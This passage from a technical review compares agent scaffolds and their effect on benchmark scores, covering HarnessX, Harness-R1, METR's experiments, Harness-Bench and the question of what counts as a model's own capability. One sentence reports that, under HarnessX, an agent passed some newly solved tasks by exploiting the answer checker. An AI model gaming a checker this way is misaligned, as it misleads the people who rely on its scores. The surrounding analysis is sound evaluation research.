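None of these changes was clearly different from zero. The choice of scaffold affected scores far more than training did, and average scores ranged from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands. The scaffold also had a much larger effect than training on how often the model searched, edited and ran tests.

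This is weak evidence against training in many scaffolds. The model solved only about 6% of tasks, and it learned almost entirely from a fixed set of old attempts rather than from new ones made as it improved. The experiment also lacked a model trained by reinforcement learning in a single scaffold, which would have shown whether variety helps. It does show that exposing a model to several scaffolds is not enough to make it perform similarly in all of them.

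### How HarnessX edits a scaffold

A model can also rewrite the scaffold while the agent's weights stay fixed. *HarnessX* (2026) divides the scaffold into small pieces of code that run at set points, such as before a model call or after a tool returns a result. In each five-step round, an editing model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, can add, replace or remove these pieces.

1. **Run the tasks.** The agent attempts every task twice, and the program records each step and score.
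2. **Summarise the failures.** For a set of 103 research tasks, one round produces about 10 million tokens of records. The editing model reduces them to about 10,000, noting what failed in each task and which part of the scaffold may be responsible.
3. **Plan and write edits.** The model reviews what it has tried before, including kinds of change it has neglected, and writes one or more new versions of the scaffold. Each comes with a list of the tasks it should fix and those it might break. New code also needs a short test to show that it runs.
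4. **Criticise them.** A further call to the same model checks the predictions against the records, can request one revision, and ranks the candidates.
5. **Accept or reject them.** An ordinary program checks that each candidate is complete, that it runs, and that it doesn't break any task the agent had already solved. It keeps the first candidate to pass and files the rejected ones with the reason for each rejection.

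In the earlier example of the shop's discount bug, suppose the records show that the agent often submits a fix after running only the test that had failed. An edit could make the scaffold run all the tests before accepting a fix. If the edit catches the broken price display without harming other tasks, it becomes part of the scaffold for the next round.

HarnessX improved 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark over up to 15 rounds of edits, with an average gain of 14.5 percentage points across all 15. The weakest model usually gained the most. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 53.0% to 97.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 83.6% to 94.8%. But these are mostly scores from each run's best round, on the same tasks that guided the edits, so the gains on new tasks could be much smaller. A task also counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded.

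The acceptance check also accepted some harmful edits. On customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, the editing model added similar reminders in round after round. Success rose from 89.5% to 100%, but later reminders conflicted with earlier ones, and adding a sixth lowered it to 80.7%. Each reminder had made some tasks less reliable without causing both attempts to fail, so the check had not rejected it. In another case, a new search tool raised the score from 74.8% to 79.6%, but the agent passed some of the newly solved tasks by exploiting the answer checker.

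A single scaffold may not suit every task. With one scaffold, GPT-5.4 started at 73.8% on the research tasks, never scored higher, and ended at 49.5%. When HarnessX kept several versions of the scaffold and sent each task to the one that had worked best on similar tasks, the final score was 87.4%. Replacing the separate planning, writing and criticism stages with one editing agent gave a final score of 86.4%, so those stages contributed little to accuracy.

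### Training the editor

HarnessX prompts a general model to write the edits. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-R1*, instead used reinforcement learning to train a separate model with 9 billion weights as an editor. It reads a summary of an agent's failures on a batch of tasks and writes one patch to the scaffold. The program then reruns the agent on the whole batch, including the tasks it had solved before. The editor's reward is the average change in the agent's reward,

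r = (1/n) Σᵢ (Rᵢ,after − Rᵢ,before)

or zero if the patch doesn't work. Suppose an agent solves four tasks out of ten. A patch that fixes three failures but breaks one success leaves it with six, and earns a reward of 0.2. The editor writes eight patches for each batch, and GRPO makes the better ones more likely.

The agent, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 44.3% on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of database tasks, and 53.6% with the trained editor's patches. Shao and colleagues also prompted six much larger models to write patches, and with those the agent averaged between 44.3% and 48.8%. This comparison favours the trained editor, because the larger models had not practised on the three benchmarks or learned from the results of earlier patches.

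A separate test addressed the main weakness in the HarnessX results. For each benchmark, the editor saw ten failures and wrote one patch. The program then applied these patches to 1,270 other tasks, and success rose by 8.9 points on average. Patches from two large prompted models lowered success by 4.3 and 0.4 points.

Shao and colleagues also switched off parts of the patches. Removing code that checked or changed an action before it took effect lowered performance by 3.9 points, and removing code that helped the agent recover afterwards lowered it by 3.3. Removing changes at the start of a run or before a decision lowered it by less than a point each. Most of the benefit therefore came from software that intervened during the run, not from extra advice to the model.

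### Which models benefit

In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the editing model and the agent independently to separate the ability to improve a scaffold from the ability to use the improvements. The editing models could change skills, which are written procedures that an agent loads when it needs them. On one benchmark, they could also change prompts and memories.

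The choice of editor made little difference. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst of seven editors differed by at most 3.1 points. On one benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B's edits helped more than those of Claude Opus 4.6. For one task, the two models wrote skills with essentially the same steps, and the agent solved the task with either one.

The choice of agent mattered more. The table shows the largest gain that each agent got from any of three editors.

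| Agent | SWE-bench Verified before edits | Largest gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 |

The strongest models had less to gain because they already solved many of the tasks, while the weakest often failed to use the help. On another benchmark, Lin and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs and followed it in 14% of those. Claude Opus 4.6 loaded one in 96% of its runs and followed it in 76% of those. Qwen also drifted further from the instructions as a run went on.

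HarnessX found that its weakest model usually gained the most. The two systems edited different things, which could explain why their results seem to contradict each other. HarnessX could add code that changes an action or runs a check whether or not the model follows advice, while a written skill helps only if the model loads and follows it.

### Small gains on unfamiliar games

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested whether models could build a scaffold and then improve it for tasks they had not seen. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. Players get credit for finishing levels, but less if they take more actions than people did.

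Each model started with a nearly empty project, wrote a complete scaffold for playing the games, and then used it to play. After five practice games, the model received the scores, costs and full records, and could revise any of its code. It did this twice, without human edits or advice. The researchers tested every version on 20 other games whose results the model never received. They ran nine combinations of model and reasoning effort three times each, producing 27 scaffolds.

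| Average change after two revisions | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Practice games | +8.42 | not given here |
| Other games | +2.80 | −1.44 to 7.35 |
| Difference between the two | 5.62 | 1.78 to 9.77 |
| Other games, choosing the version that did best in practice | +4.53 | 0.81 to 8.68 |

The interval for the other games includes zero, so the revisions may not have helped on average. The interval also includes useful gains, and the study could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more. Nine scaffolds improved by at least five points, three got worse by at least that much, and 15 changed by less. One rose from 29.2 to 53.6 at almost the same cost after the model revised the scaffold's memory and action limits. Another became much cheaper to run, but its score fell from 44.0 to 22.0.

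The models were allowed to leave a scaffold alone, but all 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines. Choosing the version with the best practice score would have kept the original in nine of the 27 cases and cut the number of scaffolds that got worse from 12 to five. Lehmann and Vahdati devised that rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test. HarnessX already separates writing an edit from accepting it, though its check uses the same tasks that prompted the edit.

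*Beneath the Surface* (2026) also describes repeated scaffold editing as redistributing success, with gains on some tasks and losses on others. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, average scores rose on 13 of the 20 games and fell on the other seven.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits from automatic scaffold editing on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The editing started from VISTA, a scaffold that people had already developed for the games, whereas Lehmann and Vahdati's models had to build their own. With VISTA and some other scaffolds developed under human guidance, Claude Opus 5 scored 100 on the public games. With scaffolds it built itself, the model averaged 40.0 on 20 of those games after two revisions. The human-guided projects used different development and selection methods, so the gap does not measure the value of human guidance alone.

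A stronger model may also need less scaffolding. GPT-6 Astra scored between 92.6 and 97.6 with scaffolds it had built, and 99.9 on the official leaderboard with a simple scaffold that preserved its reasoning between steps.

### How far anyone has run the cycle

Together, these methods suggest a cycle in which a model or a person finds a better scaffold, training moves some of its benefit into the weights, and the stronger model becomes the starting point for another scaffold. EvoIn, described in the previous section, covered the first two steps when it taught a model procedures from improved scaffolds and tested the model in the original scaffold.

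Harness-R1 gives some evidence about the last step. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned the agent itself, which raised its average from 44.3% to 59.2%. They then trained a new editor for it, whose patches raised the average to 64.2%.

| Success rate | ALFWorld | WebShop | Database tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 40.6% | 31.2% | 61.0% |
| Original agent with patches | 53.2% | 42.2% | 65.3% |
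| Fine-tuned agent | 71.2% | 42.6% | 63.7% |
| Fine-tuned agent with new patches | 84.0% | 43.0% | 65.7% |

On WebShop, patches and fine-tuning each raised the original agent's score by about 11 points, but combining them added almost nothing more, perhaps because they fixed many of the same failures. On ALFWorld, the new patches helped the fine-tuned agent as much as the first patches had helped the original. Training a model therefore doesn't necessarily eliminate the gains available from improving its scaffold. However, the fine-tuning was a separate improvement, not an attempt to train the first patches into the weights. Shao and colleagues leave repeated rounds of patching and fine-tuning to future work.

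*HarnessX* changes the scaffold and the weights in the same loop. After each round, an editing model uses records of the agent's attempts to revise the scaffold, and GRPO trains the agent on the same records. Each GRPO group contains attempts at one task made with several recent versions of the scaffold. If the agent guessed wrong with an older version but searched first and succeeded with a newer one, training makes it more likely to search first.

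With Qwen3.5-9B, training the weights as well raised the best score from 37.4% to 41.7% on the research tasks and from 49.0% to 54.0% on WebShop. By the last round, the advantage had narrowed to 3.4 and 4.0 points. Each benchmark had only about 100 tasks, so these differences represent only a few tasks, and the model was scored on the same tasks it trained on. The experiment also didn't include a model trained in a fixed scaffold, so some of the gain might have come from reinforcement learning alone.

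*ModHarness-RL* (2026) also alternates between the two kinds of update, but tries to limit the scaffold to what the model cannot learn for itself. It tests each proposed piece of guidance on attempts from earlier in training, and adds that guidance to the scaffold only if the failure it addresses has persisted as the model improved.

HarnessX ran for many rounds but did not test the trained model in its original scaffold, so it doesn't show how much of the scaffold's benefit had moved into the weights. A fuller test of the cycle would measure this after each round of training, then build the next scaffold and check both the model and the scaffold on new tasks.

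## How much the scaffold still changes the score

HarnessX and similar systems rewrote the scaffold and raised some agents' scores by tens of points, but mostly on the tasks that had guided the edits. Other researchers moved finished models between existing scaffolds without changing the tasks, and found score differences ranging from about 1 to 39 percentage points.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

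In March 2024, METR compared the effects of training and scaffolding on 195 tasks, from repairing a broken server to answering hard questions with a web browser. It tested several versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold, which had a short prompt, a shell and Python. The success rate rose from 5% with the raw model, which had learned only to predict text, to 30% with OpenAI's June 2023 release. That gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

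METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold in three stages. It switched to OpenAI's own format for tool calls, added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and finally had the model propose eight actions at every step, with a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picking one. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

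METR probably overestimated the gain from training, because it spent only a day or two working out how to prompt the raw model. It may also have underestimated the gain from scaffolding, because it left out many known techniques. Still, it found it hard to improve much on a simple loop. AutoGPT and a ReAct agent built with LangChain, a popular software library, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

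### Native scaffolds against generic ones

Claude Code and Codex should have an advantage over generic scaffolds because their developers have tuned them to their own models and may also train those models in them. In February 2026, METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own, more elaborate scaffold. Before each action, Triframe makes one model call for advice, several to propose actions, and others to rate the proposals. It then carries out only the top-rated action.

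METR compared scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent has an even chance of completing. It tested Claude Code against ReAct with Opus, and Codex against Triframe with GPT-5. ReAct and Triframe are METR's own scaffolds, and METR used the one in which each model had done better in preliminary tests. To see how much the results depended on the particular tasks, it recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which gives no reason to prefer either. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans against Codex but is not statistically significant.

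One possible reason is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while these tasks had no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted. Opus in Claude Code sometimes completed a four-step plan and submitted a poor solution instead of starting again. A shortage of tokens probably wasn't the cause, since allowing Claude Code four times as many barely changed the result. However, METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a related model that may be better at using Codex.

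The result can depend on which generic scaffold is used. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Mini-SWE-agent lacks Triframe's advice and ratings. The tasks also differ from METR's, so the choice of generic scaffold may not fully explain the different result.

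*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used private tasks to reduce the risk that models had already seen them. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of 80 tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in a neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in the neutral one. The 95% interval for the Opus difference runs from 10 points worse in Anthropic's scaffold to 7.5 points better, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful advantage.

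In late 2026 Ramp, a business software company, compared models in their native scaffolds with the same models in a scaffold that offered only a Bash shell. The blogger micjm looked at 13 of the models in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) and listed the three whose scores fell most in the Bash-only scaffold and the three whose scores fell least.

| Model | Native scaffold | Bash only | Change in points |
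|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

micjm found that models with higher scores on a general intelligence index tended to lose less, but the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051) and explained only 30% of the variation. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index scores, 42 and 41, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder 0.8. The way each developer trains its models may matter as much as their general ability, and a sample of 13 is too small to separate the two.

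Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, and both models in four other scaffolds. Their three benchmarks covered general terminal use, professional work and hard command-line tasks. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of the three, and Codex was never the best for GPT. Beating all four alternatives is a demanding standard, because the best of them may owe its lead partly to luck. Each model's native scaffold beat the average of the four alternatives in five of the six pairings of model and benchmark.

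### Scaffolds that suit one model and not another

The results that Li and colleagues obtained on Terminal-Bench 4, the hardest of their benchmarks, vary far more than those of METR or Arjmandi.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
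| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | not tested |

Claude beat GPT by 8 points in OpenHands but lost to it by 30 in Pi. Each agent attempted the 63 tasks only once, so a score near 50% has a standard error of √(0.25/63), or about 6 points. The 8-point lead could therefore be chance, but Claude's 27-point drop from OpenHands to Pi is much harder to explain by chance.

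Some of the differences come from small design choices. Pi's shell has no default time limit, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks got stuck on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own limit on more than half of its shell calls in Pi, so it depended less on the scaffold to set one. OpenHands ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failed action. This rule stopped 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi had kept leaving out a required part of an edit command.

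One task was to move a text box in an image. In both Pi and openJiuwen, Kimi ran a script in the image editor GIMP that lacked the command to quit. Pi waited until the 40-minute deadline, and the run failed. In openJiuwen, the shell timed out after 300 seconds and reported the timeout to Kimi. That report let Kimi identify the missing command. It then found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked the image and passed.

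Kimi's score in Pi also includes failures that had nothing to do with its decisions. Connection errors with the model's provider cut off 25 of its 62 Pi runs on Terminal-Bench 4, and Li and colleagues counted these runs as failures. They argue that a scaffold should cope with such interruptions. Counting them makes sense for choosing a product, but it makes the score a less accurate measure of Kimi itself.

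*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 work tasks, such as updating records and preparing reports. A program checked the finished files, gave partial credit, and set the score to zero for a prohibited action. Nine of the models scored between 5.0 and 9.5 points higher in their best scaffold than in their worst. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose.

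Qwen often tried to use tools that Goose did not have. In the 261 Goose runs the researchers inspected, Qwen made 69 such requests, 68 of them for a file-reading tool that OpenCode provides. Other models read the files through Goose's shell instead. Even when Qwen got access to the files, it sometimes failed to use what it had learned to finish the work.

Goose and Nanobot had the lowest average scores of the seven scaffolds. Without them, Qwen's gap falls from 39.2 points to 6.8, and the median gap for the ten models falls from 7.0 to about 3.8. The size of the change shows how much the largest gaps depended on these two scaffolds, though removing the two worst after seeing the results will always make the others look more alike.

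Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching scaffolds to models improves results. They chose the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks, then tested the choice on the others. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, matching changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points, but it raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points. An agent can earn most of the credit for a task and still leave out something the user needs, so the choice of scaffold may matter more when partial work is useless.

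A third large effect comes from GAIA, the set of questions that require browsing and other tools. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published his predictions before testing five models in three scaffolds:

- a standard ReAct loop
- a team made up of a planner, an actor and a rater
- a planner that writes a complete plan, followed by an executor that carries it out

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the three-role team. GPT-5.5's scores differed between scaffolds by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Among the three Claude models, Opus had the largest gap on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold.

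The 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault involving Anthropic's service. When Starace counted these as wrong answers, the gap fell to 14 points. The ReAct loop also had no text editor, and its web tools differed from those of the other two scaffolds, which had identical tools. Across both levels, Opus gained about as much from the planner and executor as from the team of three, so the tools may explain part of those scaffolds' lead over ReAct.

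Starace also turned off reasoning in all the models to control costs. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan probably helps more when the model can't reason before acting, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much the scaffold matters for reasoning models in normal use.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an effect of similar size on a small set of simulated customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 26.7 points, and ReAct scored lowest for all three models tested. Yet METR's ReAct loop did as well as Claude Code, so the label "ReAct" is a poor predictor of a scaffold's performance.

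### Accuracy for a given cost

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues make the strongest claim for the importance of scaffolds, which concerns accuracy and cost together. They analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both measures. On most of its benchmarks, models run both in a scaffold built for that benchmark and in a shared generalist scaffold, where they act by writing Python code.

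The researchers first predicted an agent's accuracy from the benchmark and the cost of the run:

log(p / (1 − p)) = benchmark + β × log(cost)

Here *p* is the share of tasks solved, and β measures how accuracy changes with cost. The left side gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The equation explained about 52% of the variation, after adjusting for the number of terms. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

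In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the generalist scaffold's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in algorithms cuts the cost of running models about tenfold a year, so switching scaffolds in those cases would cut costs as much as roughly two years of that progress.

If a larger model solves more tasks but also costs more, the cost term can offset much of its advantage, so the choice of model seems to matter little. Including cost is useful to someone with a fixed budget, but the result doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models for accuracy alone. The result also depends on one generalist scaffold, and the specialist scaffolds may be too closely fitted to their benchmarks to do as well elsewhere.

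Other comparisons also found that cost can vary widely even when accuracy does not. Researchers at Shandong University ran five models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on nearly 500 software tasks. Dickson (2026) reports in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* that the most elaborate and the most minimal scaffold had equivalent success rates within a margin of five points, while the third did worse. The same model's cost per task varied up to threefold across scaffolds.

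Among the 45 hardest of those tasks, a median of 13% switched between success and failure when the scaffold changed. Just as many switched when the agent ran again in the same scaffold. In a study that runs each task once, ordinary variation between runs can therefore look like an effect of the scaffold.

Scaffolds that cost more to run did not reliably produce better results. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% in Pi at $4.66 per task, but 52.4% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 per task. DeepSeek Harness made more than four times as many calls to the model. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much to run in Nanobot as in OpenClaw, but completed fewer tasks in full.

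### How one bad scaffold changes a variance split

Some studies report how much of the variation in their results is due to the model and how much is due to the scaffold. Bandel and colleagues' Exgentic study compared five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), model choice explained more of the variation in overall performance among closed models than agent design did, although the design still mattered for individual models.

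Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, carried out a more detailed split of leaderboard results. If P is the probability that an agent solves a task, his model is

log(P / (1 − P)) = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty

with a constant left out here. The "pair" term covers anything that the separate model and scaffold terms do not explain. It includes a scaffold that suits one model especially well, but also random variation and unrecorded changes to the scaffold's version or number of attempts.

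| Leaderboard data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so the full data can't reliably separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. The second row uses only runs where every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold has at least two models. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the scaffold's share is wide, from 2% to 39%.

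*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the same leaderboard and found larger scaffold effects. For models tested in several scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scores was 15.6 points, compared with 12.0 points for scaffolds tested with several models. Repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points.

These figures measure the gap between the best and worst entry in each group, so one poor entry can make them much larger. A scaffold's name also doesn't always refer to the same software. The software company EPAM submitted its agent three times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agent solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Teams also choose their models and scaffolds together, so neither analysis can show what caused the differences.

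The following invented scores show how much a variance split depends on the scaffolds in the sample. Scaffolds 1 to 3 all work well. The last two rows are alternative versions of a fourth scaffold.

| Invented scores | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold 1 | 48 | 58 | 68 |
| Scaffold 2 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Scaffold 3 | 52 | 62 | 72 |
| Scaffold 4, broken for every model | 10 | 20 | 30 |
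| Scaffold 4, broken only for model A | 10 | 60 | 70 |

With the first three scaffolds, the models average 50, 60 and 70, which gives a variance of 66.7. The scaffolds average 58, 60 and 62, which gives a variance of 2.7. The model's share is therefore 66.7/(66.7 + 2.7), or 96%. Adding the scaffold that is broken for every model raises the variance between scaffolds to 302 and leaves the variance between models unchanged.

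| Scaffolds in the invented study | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| 1 to 3, and one broken for every model | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| 1 to 3, and one broken only for model A | 60% | 14% | 26% |

Every row uses the same models and the same three working scaffolds, but adding one bad scaffold changes the main source of the score differences from almost entirely the model to mostly the scaffold. In the last row, the added scaffold fails badly with only one model, much as Goose does with Qwen.

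Bulut found a real case of this in the SWE-bench data. One run of Gemini 3 Pro had a reported score of 69.6%, but its results file marked every task as unsolved. The file for a Claude 3.7 Sonnet run marked 89.8% of tasks as unsolved, although the run's reported score was 52.8%. Including these two faulty files would have raised the estimated variance of the pair term from 0.29 to 1.67.

The model's share also depends on which models are compared. Bulut's SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and models improved greatly over that time, which increases the model's share. Two current models differ less, so the scaffold could matter more when choosing between them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise treats the scaffolds on a leaderboard as a sample of current designs, so its conclusions about a model apply only to similar scaffolds.

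Bulut predicted the scores of held-out runs from other runs of the same model and other runs of the same scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, the average error was 7.4 points, compared with 7.2 when he averaged only the model's other runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the error was 4.1 points with the scaffold data and 4.9 without it. Knowing the scaffold therefore did little to improve predictions for a typical run, though the test could miss a rare but severe mismatch between model and scaffold.

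### Stronger models and different tasks

If models have learned to do what scaffolds once did, newer and stronger models should depend less on scaffolds. Some of the evidence fits this, including *Harness-Bench*, where scores varied less between scaffolds for models with higher average scores (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen). But the strongest model's rate of fully completed tasks still varied by about 9 points between scaffolds.

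Wang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, varied parts of one scaffold with four models. A planning component made weaker models more accurate but mainly saved money for stronger ones. Models that were good at using Bash worked well with Bash alone, while the others benefited from ready-made tools. Context management became more valuable as the context limit tightened, mostly because it prevented runs from failing when their history no longer fitted. Training can therefore reduce the value of one part of a scaffold and leave another just as necessary.

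A strong model can still do badly in an unsuitable scaffold, as Claude Opus 5 did in Pi. A scaffold's effect also depends on the type of task. In Arjmandi's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.0 points lower in its native scaffold on 61 tasks from code repositories but 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. These effects almost cancelled out in the average. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. Li and colleagues found that the best scaffold varied by benchmark for four of their five models.

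In several studies of coding tasks, a capable model's score often varied by only a few points between well-built scaffolds, and the native scaffold was not reliably the best. In the wider set of results, a badly matched scaffold can lower even a strong model's score by more than 20 points. None of the studies compared the same set of scaffolds before and after agentic training, so they can't establish whether that training is why the differences are small. METR's 2024 experiment came closest, but it tested the raw GPT-4 only in the simplest scaffold, so it couldn't show whether better scaffolds would have helped the model more before its training than after.

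## Whether a model's own capability can be told apart from its scaffold

GPT-6.1 Terra scored 70.4% in its native scaffold and 60.6% with only a Bash shell. Anyone describing how good the model itself is has to pick one of these scores or deny that the model has a score of its own. The phrase "the model's own capability" has at least four meanings, and the answer depends on which one is meant.

### Four meanings

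Let S(m, s) be the score of model *m* in scaffold *s* on some set of tasks. The model's own capability could then mean:

- its fixed-scaffold score, S(m, s₀), where s₀ is one simple scaffold that every model shares, such as mini-SWE-agent
- its best-scaffold score, the highest S(m, s) over all the scaffolds that someone could build and run within a stated budget
- its unaided response, or what it can do in one reply without tools or further calls
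- nothing separate at all, because S(m, s) is a joint property of the model and the scaffold

Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing models with a fixed scaffold to predict their performance in typical use, provided it is the scaffold people will actually use. To find a model's maximum performance, they recommend testing it with several scaffolds and taking the best result.

The best-scaffold score needs a budget because a scaffold could otherwise contain a program that solves the task, or a stronger model. This score is also hard to measure. Nobody can try every scaffold, so the true best may be higher than any observed score, but picking the highest of several noisy scores pushes the estimate up. Suppose five equally good scaffolds each get one run on 63 tasks, with a true success rate near 50%. Each score has a standard error of about 6 points, so if the errors are independent, the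 best of the five will be about 7 points too high on average. Testing the chosen scaffold again on new tasks removes this upward bias.

Even an unaided response depends on outside software. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that the core of a language model only turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. Other software has to convert text into tokens, use the scores to pick the next token, add it to the text, and run the network again. A 30,000-token chain of thought therefore takes about 30,000 passes, and the growing text serves as a record of the work so far. This is already a loop with external memory, though few people would call it a scaffold.

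Whether capability is only a joint property is partly an empirical matter. If each scaffold added the same number of points to every model, then

S(m, s) = a(m) + b(s)

and a(m) would describe the model alone, at least for comparing models. Gundlach and colleagues found cases on both sides. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific tasks, moving from a generalist scaffold to one built for the benchmark consistently made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a similar switch helped some models and hurt others. The ranking of models stayed much the same across scaffolds on SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, but changed substantially on most of the others.

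### Four cases

These meanings differ most clearly in four awkward cases. Three come from experiments described earlier, and the fourth is a model that has learned to browse the web but has no network access.

| Case | Fixed simple scaffold | Best scaffold within a budget | Unaided response | Joint property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, and a student trained on records of its 85-call scaffold | Student leads, about 36% to 31% | Original reaches at least 43.6% | Student leads, about 36% to 31% | 43.6% belongs to the original with its scaffold |
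| GPT-6.1 Terra outside its native scaffold | 60.6% | At least 70.4% | Can write commands but not run them | Two scores for two pairs |
| Claude Opus 5 building its own scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 | 40.0, if building is part of the run | 100, with human-guided scaffolds | Can write code for a scaffold but not play | 40.0 and 100 describe different pairs |
| Skilled browser user without a network | Fails, unless the fixed scaffold has access | Succeeds, if the budget allows access | Can only describe the search | Fails in one pair, succeeds in another |

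In the experiment by Gai and colleagues, whether training made the model more capable depends on what "capable" means. The student gives better single responses than the original model, but training brought out only part of what the original could already do with help from a scaffold. Putting the student in the same scaffold might raise its score further.

Fixed-scaffold scoring attributes Terra's 9.8-point drop to the model, while best-scaffold scoring attributes it to the shell. The lower score is more relevant to a company that plans to use its own simple scaffold, and the higher score to a safety tester who wants to know the most that someone could get out of the model.

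The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that a budget has to specify who may write the scaffold. Claude Opus 5's score of 100 includes some of the skill of the people who guided the scaffolds' development, while its 40.0 does not, and either could be the "best" score depending on the budget. The case without a network shows that the budget also has to specify what the agent may reach. The best-scaffold score gives a usable answer in all four cases if these conditions are stated. Otherwise, two testers could report very different capabilities for the same weights.

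### What it is for a model to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin propose a definition based on philosophical work about human abilities. On their definition, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries to do X. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a version of this definition in its guide to describing capability tests.

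Their running example is Kevin, who can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail in bad light without losing the ability. He may also get every vase right because he has seen them all before with their labels, but that isn't evidence that he can detect forgeries. Similarly, a model that has a skill can fail a test because the prompt is unsuitable, and a model that lacks it can pass because the test answers leaked.

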